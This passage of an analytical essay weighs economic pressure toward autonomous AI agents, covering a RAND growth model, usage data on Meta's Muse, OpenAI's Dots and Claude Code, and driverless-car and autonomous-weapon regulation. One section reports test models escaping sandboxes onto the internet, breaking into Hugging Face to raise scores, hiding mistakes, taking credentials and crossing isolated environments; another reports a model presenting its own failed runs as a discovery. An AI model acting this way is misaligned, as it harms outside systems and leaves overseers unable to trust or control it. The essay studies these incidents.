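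$$g_A=\frac{\lambda R}{A^{0.45}}$$

where R is research effort and λ is a constant that makes technology grow by 0.9 per cent in 2025. Each time A doubles, research effort has to rise by about 37 per cent to keep technology growing at the same rate. In the tool economy, AI makes each human researcher between 10 and 90 per cent more productive. In the agent economy, agents do research themselves, and each is worth between 1 and 20 human researchers.

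The number of agents depends on computing hardware. The economy spends between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its output on hardware, whose price falls by 15 per cent a year, so by 2045 the same money buys about 26 times as much. A conversion rate sets how many agents each unit of hardware can run, and this rate varies a thousandfold between simulations. At some date between 2026 and 2030, the conversion rate starts to rise as prices fall. Sytsma calls this self-replication, but in the equations firms run more agents because agents have become cheaper, and no agent decides to copy itself.

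He simulated both economies 1,000 times from 2025 to 2045. Each run drew the uncertain numbers at random from their ranges and started both economies from the same position.

### The size of the gap

| Economy | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

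On average, the agent economy is about 3.6 times as large as the tool economy by 2045, but a few explosive runs pull this average up. In some of them, the agent economy is larger by several orders of magnitude. The median difference in growth, 2.6 percentage points a year, is a better guide to the typical run. Over twenty years, an economy that grows by 4.6 per cent a year ends up about 1.7 times as large as one that grows by 2.0 per cent, which is still a very large gain.

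The economy with tools does better in about 2 per cent of runs, by a tenth of a point on average. Sytsma explains that in these runs agents are inefficient and short of computing power. Judging by the equations, another reason seems to be that human researchers get a boost from tools only in the economy with tools. A real economy with agents could keep its tools as well, so these runs are weak evidence that tools alone would ever do better.

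To see which assumptions affect the gap most, he measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the gap after he shuffled each input. The conversion rate from hardware to agents mattered most, but the share of output spent on hardware and the agents' productivity in research also mattered a great deal. He calls the evidence for the hardware share weak and the ranges for the other two highly speculative.

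Spending on hardware is the easiest of these to check. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) put American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5 per cent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average for 2009 to 2024, though much of that spending has nothing to do with AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that the AI build-out will average about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, and computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical site. So spending is well above the bottom of RAND's range and well below the top. But the same chips can run a chatbot or an agent, so the spending doesn't show which of the two economies people are building.

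Sytsma also reports that partial integration gains much less than complete integration. Where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, growth barely improves. Where they make up 90 per cent or more, the agent economy is growing faster by 2045. Different passages give the margin as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points. He argues that only a very large number of agents can more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and suggests that gradual adoption may therefore capture only a fraction of the benefit.

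I doubt that the simulations support this advice. Nobody in the model chooses the share of researchers who are agents. The share is high in runs where agents are cheap and plentiful, and the economy would grow quickly in those runs anyway. Small differences in share can also mean large differences in number: a share of 50 per cent means one agent for each human researcher, 90 per cent means nine, and 99.9 per cent means 999. The top group therefore includes economies with far more agents than the others. A country that deliberately limited agents to half of its researchers might lose a lot of growth, but the model doesn't simulate that choice.

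### Generality and autonomy in one number

Sytsma describes AI in the tool economy as "never allowed (or never able)" to replace people fully. These conditions differ because a law can forbid a capable system to act alone, while a system that is never able to replace people fully is less capable. His tool economy fits the second condition, since its systems are narrow and specialised and its growth depends on the human population. The agent economy has systems that do everything at least as well as people. The best tool adds less to research (0.9 of a researcher) than the worst agent (1).

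| | A person acts on its advice | It acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | RAND's tool economy | A trading program |
| General system | Karnofsky's tool-AGI | RAND's agent economy |

The 3.8-point gap is between opposite corners of this table. To measure the effect of autonomy alone, we would have to compare two systems in the same row. Suppose a very capable system only made proposals, but one researcher who read and approved them could do the work of ten. In RAND's equation that would be a boost of 9, ten times the largest value allowed, and the gap would shrink considerably.

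The tool economy also leaves out productivity gains outside research. The study cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 per cent across a range of occupations, but uses them only to set the boost to researchers. If tools made every worker 30 per cent more productive by 2045, growth would be about 1.3 percentage points a year higher once capital had caught up, half the median gap. The gap would shrink by less than that, because workers in the agent economy could use the same tools.

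As Sytsma defines them, his two scenarios leave no room for a general system that isn't an agent, though he calls them stylised extremes and doesn't argue that intelligence implies agency. The economic-pressure reply is supposed to work even if such systems are possible, but a study that leaves them out can't show whether people would prefer agents to them.

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, separate intelligence from agency. In their model, people have different amounts of knowledge and face problems of varying difficulty. Someone who can't solve a problem may ask a more knowledgeable person, which takes up that person's time. AI has a fixed level of knowledge and a fixed supply of computing power. If it is autonomous, it can work on problems itself as well as give advice. Otherwise, it can only advise.

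With the same knowledge and computing power, output is strictly higher when AI is autonomous. AI that only advises needs people to advise, so once everyone who wants advice has it, the remaining computers stand idle. But the least knowledgeable workers earn more when AI only advises, because it helps them without competing for their work, while the most knowledgeable earn more when it is autonomous.

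This is better evidence than RAND's that autonomy has economic value of its own, but it doesn't show how much. That depends on how much computing power would otherwise be idle, and the model assumes there is plenty. It also leaves out research that speeds up growth, the cost of checking an agent's work, and accidents. A model that estimated the value of autonomy would need to include all three and set generality separately. Anthropic's framework for economic scenarios partly does this, with one setting for the share of tasks that AI affects and another for how far AI automates work instead of assisting people.

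### The price of forgoing agents

Sytsma assumed that the agents are safe. He asked how much the tool economy's other advantages, such as safety or stability, would have to be worth to make up for its lower output. For each run of the model, he added up each economy's output to 2045, discounting later years by 8 per cent a year. He imagined a planner choosing between the two economies without knowing which run would come true. He then calculated how much extra output the tool economy would need for the planner to consider the two equally good.

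A planner with little aversion to risk would need 23 per cent more, which is worth 2.8 times GDP in 2025. A very cautious planner would need 10 per cent more, or 1.2 times GDP, because the explosive runs matter little to someone who worries mainly about bad outcomes. Both GDP multiples are totals for the whole period, not yearly costs. If the gap in growth continued after 2045, they would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

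He calls the bar for the period to 2045 "relatively modest". Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives a way to judge it. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. GDP per person is about $85,000. On this scale, 1.2 times GDP corresponds to a risk of about 1 per cent that everyone dies, and 2.8 times GDP to about 2.4 per cent. Anyone who thinks agents add more risk than that by 2045 should be willing to give up the extra growth. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe was about 5 per cent, though it ran to 2070 and included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

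Jones, however, notes his earlier finding that quite large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. RAND's total counts only output, so cures that let people live longer would add to the loss from forgoing agents.

### What a company would gain

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent considers its own costs and revenue rather than these totals, and its gain can be much smaller than the economy's. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that producers kept only a tiny fraction of the benefits of technological advances between 1948 and 2001 (about 2.2 per cent, according to NBER's summary of his work, *Who Gains from Innovation?*), and that most of the rest went to consumers. Companies that build or use agents might therefore collect very little of the extra growth in RAND's model, but the gain is so large that even a small share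 is a strong incentive. In the median run, the agent economy's output in 2045 exceeds the tool economy's by roughly one year of 2025 GDP. For the United States, 2.2 per cent of that is nearly $600 billion a year.

A company can also gain more from automating than its industry does as a whole. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models companies that replace workers who are also their customers. Suppose a worker costs 100 and an AI that does the same job costs 30, so each replacement saves 70. Displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income, and would have spent half of the rest on this industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If it has ten companies, the one that replaced the worker bears only 3.5 of the loss and comes out 66.5 ahead, while the industry as a whole gains 35. The cost of fitting AI into the business rises as a company automates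 more, so each company eventually stops, but only after automating nearly twice as much as would be best for their combined profits.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, companies automate too much even though they all foresee the problem, and better AI increases the excess. This result depends on displaced workers losing income that nothing replaces. RAND's model excludes the problem by assuming that displaced workers move smoothly into other work. If Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas are right, companies could adopt agents quickly even if the growth RAND projects never arrived.

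A company can also profit from dropping the human reviewer for a reason that doesn't appear in a growth model. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) studies people who check an AI's answers and are paid only according to whether the final answer is right. As the AI improves, careful checking changes the result less often, so the bonus needed to make it worthwhile grows. Suppose careful checking costs a reviewer £5 of effort and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a bonus of £100 for each correct answer is enough. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, the bonus has to be £10,000. The paper also proposes payment schemes that avoid this problem, so a company may be able to get careful reviewers for less.

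Sytsma modelled none of these decisions. His model has no companies that choose between tools and agents and no rival countries, and it draws the share of output spent on hardware at random. His study therefore supports the adoption forecast only conditionally. If general agents become possible, safe and cheap to run, a country that goes without them gives up a lot of output, and its government will feel pressure to allow them. He doesn't estimate how likely this is or when it would happen. In *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (2025), a primer he published two months later, he wrote that AI's economic effects may take time to play out, as those of electricity and the internet did.

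The study also can't support the step from adoption to catastrophe, because it assumes that the agents do what people want. It estimates that if agents can start to multiply a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60 per cent of GDP in the median run, or about 5 per cent for each month. Sytsma warns that this figure leaves out any damage that rushing might do to the safety work the gains depend on.

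## How much autonomy companies and users have given AI agents

By the end of 2026, real companies and customers had made many of the decisions that Sytsma left out of his model, so it is possible to check the adoption forecast against what they did. That check has to distinguish whether companies sell agents, how many people use them, and how much users let them do without approval. An assistant that asks before it does anything could have ten million users, but it would still have a human in the loop.

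### Sales and users

Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that browses the web, sends emails and books travel, on September 8, 2026. OpenAI announced a rival called Dots at the end of that month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered Dots only to subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it extended Dots to its $20 plan and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the first release was small because the feature needs a lot of computing power and because OpenAI and its users had to learn how people would use it. OpenAI credits the wider release to more efficient models. One of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much on harder everyday tasks as OpenAI's top model, GPT-6 Astra.

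According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, Dots became available by default to eligible large organisations on November 18, unless an administrator opted out. These organisations could therefore get agents without choosing them, whereas the adoption forecast is about what people choose.

Mark Zuckerberg told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's agent Muse, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of them used it daily. They used it mostly for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200. The number of people who used Muse in any way each week was smaller, at just over 4 million, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal data from a few weeks after the launch.

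Within weeks, millions of people were tempted to connect an adviser to the means of acting on its advice, though in 2011 Karnofsky had doubted that any reasonable person would be. But Muse is free for ordinary use, so its popularity is weak evidence of what people would pay. Meta's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter, mainly because of its spending on AI infrastructure in general, and OpenAI reportedly expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. So far the two companies have shown that they believe agents will earn more than tools, but not that they are right.

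Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. This gives Meta a reason to make approval quick, since each extra question gives the customer a chance to change their mind.

Companies use agents widely for programming but only to a limited extent for almost all other work. A study by Anthropic, based on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with some activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports a 2026 survey of 500 large companies by the IT company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research. Only 16 per cent of the companies had deployed agents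 across the whole enterprise, and almost 60 per cent said that even their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks.

### What users let agents do without asking

The most detailed evidence on approval comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. For Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions. For products that other companies build on Anthropic's models through its public API (a connection for other software), they could see only separate tool calls, meaning single actions such as running a program or sending a message. They sampled 998,481 of these calls. To protect customers' privacy, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

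Anthropic calls any AI system an agent if it has tools for taking actions, even if it asks permission every time. This report uses a stricter definition, which requires that an agent can act without a person approving each step. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but it meets the stricter definition when the user turns on automatic approval for everything. The share of sessions with full automatic approval is therefore the closest thing available to a direct measure of how often people turn an assistant into an agent.

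Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while those with about 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Anthropic attributes the difference to trust that builds up gradually, and partly to users changing a default that never suited them. The difference could also arise because cautious users quit. Suppose 100 newcomers use the product equally often, and 20 of them approve everything automatically. If 50 of the other 80 quit, the rate among those who remain is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent, although nobody has changed their habits. Losses that lopsided are unlikely, but comparing newcomers with veterans can't rule out a smaller effect of this kind. Most veterans' sessions still included some manual approval.

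Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the moment Claude stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but experienced users may attempt harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the interruption rate doesn't show how closely they were watching the turns they left alone. Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. People were adding missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent.

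Most unattended turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds that hardly changed over several months. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. Because the rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, Anthropic argues that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

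Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed this among their alternatives to step-by-step approval. But 35 per cent of these stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and only 11 per cent asked for approval or confirmation before an action. This check also relies on the agent to judge when it needs one, so it is weakest when the agent is confidently wrong.

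Outside Claude Code, 80 per cent of the sampled tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent, which is a much looser standard than approving every action. That figure could be too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, or too low, because a customer's staff may have reviewed work later without Anthropic being able to see it. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions looked irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in this sample.

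People had some part in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving them all takes longer, which is the pressure Gwern described. Someone worried about safety might want people to be more involved in complex tasks than in simple ones.

The trend was similar inside Anthropic. From August to December 2025, average staff interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. These may be the most important numbers in the study for the AI Futures Project, which cares most about how laboratories use their own systems.

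Anthropic recommends that regulators not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. This suits Anthropic because it sells agents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reached much the same view from a general argument about automation.

Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where a user can run the code and see whether it works. The sample also gives more weight to long jobs, so an agent that edits files 500 times counts a hundred times as much as one that books a table in five steps. These figures are therefore not a reliable guide to how much autonomy hospitals or banks allow.

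Ortiz reports that OpenAI's personal assistants, called dots, need the user's approval for purchases made through the company's payment feature. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought, checks whether the shop will refund the difference, and requests the refund once the user approves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can write their own rules about what a dot may do, and that a separate check takes place before it acts.

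In this design, the user controls when money moves, and the agent does most of the work before that, including deciding what to look into. A user who approves every refund may never have thought of asking for one. The agent therefore has more initiative than a route planner, though no more power to spend money. Since users write the rules, they can also loosen them, and the share who do would be the consumer equivalent of the automatic-approval rate in Claude Code.

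### Why companies hold back

The same survey by Infosys and HfS concludes that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling" for agents. Only 12 per cent of the companies were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and only 16 per cent thought their security systems could readily handle the threats that agents bring. Companies in the Business Standard article from September 2026 assume that an agent may stray, so they restrict which systems it can reach and decide in advance when a person must step in. Sharda Tickoo, who runs the security company TrendAI in India, prefers several agents with narrow jobs to one agent with access to everything, because a wrong decision then does less damage.

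Arun Ramchandran, who runs the software company QBurst, says that most businesses should use cheaper, less capable agents for now, and not only for security reasons. This resembles Grace's claim that buyers want only as much goal-directedness as is worth the trouble. But several of the people quoted sell security or services for managing AI, and a one-time survey can't show whether limits on agents are tightening or loosening.

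How long the limits last will depend partly on companies' reasons for them. A company that restricts its agents because its security systems aren't ready will lift the restriction once it has better systems, which vendors are eager to sell. If the reason is that the company would have to pay for its agents' mistakes, the restriction will last as long as those mistakes are costly. The survey points more to security than to liability, which favours the economic-pressure reply in the long run.

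The quality of the work may be another limit. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standard it expects of its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, and the requirements the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

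Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In October, Hong and colleagues had noted that such work can still be helpful, but that a person has to evaluate it and fix each mistake. A company using it would therefore still have to pay for review.

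Epoch's results look inconsistent with Anthropic's claim that models can handle more autonomy than they get. The kind of work probably explains the difference. Programmers can test code easily, so they lose little if they let an agent run and it fails. But somebody has to read a research plan carefully to find out that it is bad.

Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making. It dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. This fits the rule that review is worth doing only while it catches enough serious errors. It also suggests that autonomy might spread one task at a time, as AI meets the standard for each, without a general decision to trust AI.

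### When agents went further than anyone allowed

All these figures concern what people permitted, but in several incidents in 2026 agents did things that nobody had permitted. In July, models that OpenAI was testing used a software flaw to get out of their closed test environment and onto the internet, and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their actions served to get a better score on the test. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had broken into companies' systems during tests in which the models had internet access by mistake. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* describes these cases and the responses. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected behaviour, including models that hid mistakes, obtained credentials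 without authorisation and communicated between environments that were supposed to be isolated.

The incidents provide little evidence about whether intelligence implies agency, because the developers had already given these models tasks and the means to act. They are more relevant to Grace's question about what kind of agent companies end up with. No customer wants an agent that breaks into another company to improve its test score, yet training produced models that would do it. But the goal was narrow and specific to a particular test, and nothing in these accounts suggests a lasting drive to gain power.

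The companies responded mostly with stronger controls. The International Bar Association reports that OpenAI promised more isolated test environments and stricter requirements throughout a model's life. Anthropic temporarily paused training and built a monitor that automatically blocks apparent escape attempts. Meta said it would investigate and publish its findings. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend monitoring and automatic limits, so the companies' response appears to support them.

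But companies kept selling agents after the incidents. Meta launched Muse, and OpenAI launched Dots, within about two months of the first disclosure. The reasons Altman gave for starting small were computing power and the need to learn how people would use the product. Defenders of the economic-pressure reply would have predicted these launches. Critics can answer that the products came with approval rules and the tests had used less restricted models, so a company could consistently tighten controls on the test models while selling the products.

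### Observations that would separate the two sides

Most of the evidence fits both views, because the critics discussed earlier mostly expected companies to sell agents. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected people to get tired of approving every step.

| What to observe | If the economic-pressure reply is right | If the critics are right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval as users gain experience | Falls | Falls | Lower among experienced Claude Code users |
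| Permissions, spending limits and monitoring | Weaken once agents are reliable enough for their owners | Stay or grow as approval falls | 80 per cent of sampled tool calls had a safeguard, with no trend to compare |
| Approval and other limits after a serious incident | Keep falling after a short pause at most | Tighten and stay tighter | Laboratories tightened their tests, while consumer sales grew |
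| Autonomy where mistakes mostly hurt outsiders | As high as elsewhere, or higher | Lower, once the law makes owners pay | Little direct evidence |

Automatic approval rates after an incident are the most useful of these measures, but a rise can have more than one explanation. Suppose 40 per cent of sessions run on automatic approval before an incident and 50 per cent do six months later. If the agents can reach the same systems as before, people have put competition and convenience ahead of caution. If the agents' owners have meanwhile cut off access to payments and customer records, they have replaced one control with another, as Narayanan and Kapoor say they should.

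Better models also complicate the comparison, because a company that stops reviewing work when the agent makes fewer mistakes is behaving sensibly on both views. The clearest evidence would come from the weeks just after an incident, before anyone releases a new model. Anthropic's curves were smooth enough that a sudden drop in automatic approval would probably stand out. Its published figures end in April 2026 at the latest, three months before OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face, so repeating the same measurements would be valuable.

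Even then, July would be an imperfect test of the critics' argument that owners limit agents that hurt them. The victims were outside companies, the agents belonged to laboratories, and ordinary users of Claude Code lost nothing. A better test would be an incident in which thousands of people lost their own money through assistants they had allowed to act alone. If most of them restored the same permissions within a few months, it would be hard to keep arguing that buyers will pay for control.

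## Driverless cars and autonomous weapons: limits on deployment under competition

Driverless cars and autonomous weapons become more useful to their owners when people stop approving each action, and governments have tried to limit both. California licenses driverless cars and has taken one company's off its roads and another's off its freeways. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without agreeing on a binding rule. Comparing the two cases helps show when a limit on autonomy can survive competition.

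### Permission in California

A company needs two permissions to sell rides in driverless cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the current steps. A company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. It must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe.

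A DMV permit covers particular places, road types, speeds and weather. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, companies must carry passengers free in the pilot stage and may charge fares only in the deployment stage. Baker (2026) notes in *Track 1A Decision*, a proposal by one of the commissioners, that the commission's permission lapses automatically if the DMV suspends a company's permit.

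The test mileage is weak evidence of safety. If a company's cars drive 50,000 miles without an injury crash, it can be 95 per cent confident only that their rate is below about one such crash every 17,000 miles (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of miles). Human drivers injure people far less often than that. Most of the evidence therefore comes after commercial service begins, so it is very important that the DMV can restrict a permit later.

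Since April 2026 the DMV has had explicit power to limit an individual company's fleet size, operating area, speed or driving weather. Police can also send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman says even a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company. Restricting the area where its cars can drive costs the company much more.

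### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise, then part of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. The city had asked the commission to require the cars to meet safety standards before the services expanded, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The same month, a Cruise car hit a fire engine, and the DMV halved the company's permitted fleet of 300, as NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports.

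On October 2 a Cruise car was involved in a collision that seriously injured a pedestrian, after a person driving another car had hit her. Just over three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, with immediate effect and no end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

The California DMV suspended Cruise partly for withholding information. According to its order, Cruise failed to disclose, at a meeting the day after the crash, that the car had tried to pull over after the impact. This manoeuvre increased the risk of further injury to the pedestrian and may have caused it. The DMV argued that the omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

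Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service. General Motors stopped paying for it in December 2024, citing a more competitive market and the time and money needed to expand.

### Waymo's growth and the freeway bar

Waymo kept growing. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that in November 2025 the DMV widened the area where Waymo's cars could drive, when the company was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that a year later it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas.

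Freeways were the exception to this progress. On May 18, 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to prevent this. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that in November three more Waymos entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective November 11, until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

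Waymo emphasised that the incidents near the construction site caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company kept its permit for city streets. It also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order did not apply. Potter notes that safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026.

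A good record in ordinary traffic can hide a rare situation that the cars handle badly. Cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistake, which may be why three of them entered one closure. Gwern had said this kind of shared failure might slow the adoption of agents.

### Did safety bring commercial success?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use driverless cars to support their wider claim that companies will pay for control over AI. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety record and the most success. Cruise expanded more aggressively and was about to close. Uber's driverless unit had a lax safety culture, and Uber was forced to sell it. Tesla was also aggressive, but they thought it was too early to judge how it would fare. They believe safety helped cause these outcomes.

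Four companies, one with no result yet, are too few to establish this, and there are other explanations. Developing driverless cars takes many years and a great deal of money, so an owner's patience matters, as General Motors' reasons for leaving suggest. Skill may explain both outcomes, because a company with better software will crash less and have a better product to sell. Cruise was also still expanding when it lost its permits, just over three weeks after the crash, so the DMV took its cars off the road before customers had much chance to abandon them.

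Safety probably did matter, but mainly because a regulator punished carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation played a "small but helpful role", yet they also think Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence. If they are right about Cruise, the role was not small. Giving regulators more of the credit would strengthen their case, but it would also make the case weaker evidence about markets that have no regulator.

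The best evidence that companies limit themselves is Waymo's decision to stop driving on freeways outside California, which nobody ordered it to do. But California's ban had already made the problem widely known, and Waymo may have wanted to head off similar orders in other states.

Defenders of the economic-pressure reply can also claim some support from this history. Both companies wanted to remove the safety driver, and Waymo now does so on a large scale. California has limited where and how the cars drive, but it has not required a person to approve their decisions.

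### What makes the limit enforceable

California can enforce its limits on driverless taxis largely for four reasons. The taxis drive on public roads, where anyone can see them, and a driver filmed the Waymo that tried to pass the highway patrol. The harm falls mostly on people nearby, who can complain to officials with power over the company. Investigators can usually connect a crash to a particular car and company. The company also needs continuing permission to operate, and if it moved its cars to Texas, it would lose its passengers in San Francisco.

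A simple condition shows how these facts work together. A company or country that cares only about its own gains will obey a limit when

$$dP > G$$

A competitor has reason to obey a limit when G, its gain from breaking the limit, is less than d × P, where d is the chance that somebody detects the breach and proves who was responsible, and P is what the competitor would then lose. Suppose a taxi company could earn $1 million by driving on forbidden freeways, but would be caught nine times in ten and lose a permit worth $100 million. Its expected loss is $90 million, so it obeys. In this case d is high because breaches are visible and blame is clear, and P is the value of the permit.

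The Cruise case shows that assigning blame can still depend on what a company discloses. The crash was public, but Cruise left out an important part of what its car did next. The DMV found out anyway, and the omission was one of the reasons for the suspension.

Political support for the limit can also weaken. In R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer blame Congress for failing to pass two bills in 2017 that would have set national rules for driverless cars and overridden some state ones. They note that more than 278,000 people died in American traffic between 2018 and 2024 and argue that earlier adoption would have saved many lives, though they don't attribute all those deaths to the delay. They also warn that China is catching up.

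Frazier and Thierer make a serious argument that driverless cars would save lives because they are far safer than human drivers. If the cars are that safe, limiting them would lead to more injuries, which is a good reason to restrict them only on freeways. Frazier and Thierer's argument about China is the economic-pressure reply applied to lawmakers. If Congress accepted it, federal law could take away some of the powers that let California act.

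### Autonomous weapons

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN expert group on these weapons (GGE on LAWS) provisionally defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening. Gwern had already described how a shortage of drone operators pushed the US Air Force toward autonomy.

The expert group spent three years on a set of elements for an international instrument and agreed on them by consensus in 2026. At a conference in Geneva, 128 countries then agreed on November 21 to start drafting over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Both agreements left open whether the instrument would be binding.

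The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners see Russia as the main obstacle, and that the conference decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Supporters could write a treaty without the objectors, but it would mostly bind countries that have less of the technology to give up.

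The talks are also slow. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, and Brazil and six other countries proposed starting them, but the conference did not agree. It gave itself until 2028 to work out a possible accord. Until then, nothing in the agreement stops the United States and Russia, which ABC News describes as wanting more freedom, from developing these weapons further.

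Competition between countries removes most of what makes California's limits work. An inspector can't tell whether a weapon is autonomous by looking at it, because the same drone could wait for a person's approval on one flight and choose its own target on the next. Armies also keep their software secret. The weapons mainly harm the enemy, whose people have no vote in the country using them. After a strike, a government can insist that a person made the decision, and outsiders may have no records to check. No authority can withdraw a powerful country's permission to use its own weapons.

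In the condition above, d and P are both low while G may be very high. Suppose an army values the advantage from autonomous weapons at 50 units, has a 20 per cent chance of exposure, and would lose 100 units if exposed. Its expected loss is only 20, so it breaks the rule. Better inspections that raised the chance of exposure to 60 per cent would change its decision. But if the penalty were only 40, even certain exposure would not deter the army.

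Often the main penalty for breaking a rule against autonomous weapons is that rivals will build them too. This deters a country only if it believes its rivals would otherwise hold back. If each side expects the other to build them anyway, neither has this reason to follow the rule, so believing that autonomous weapons are inevitable makes them more likely to be built.

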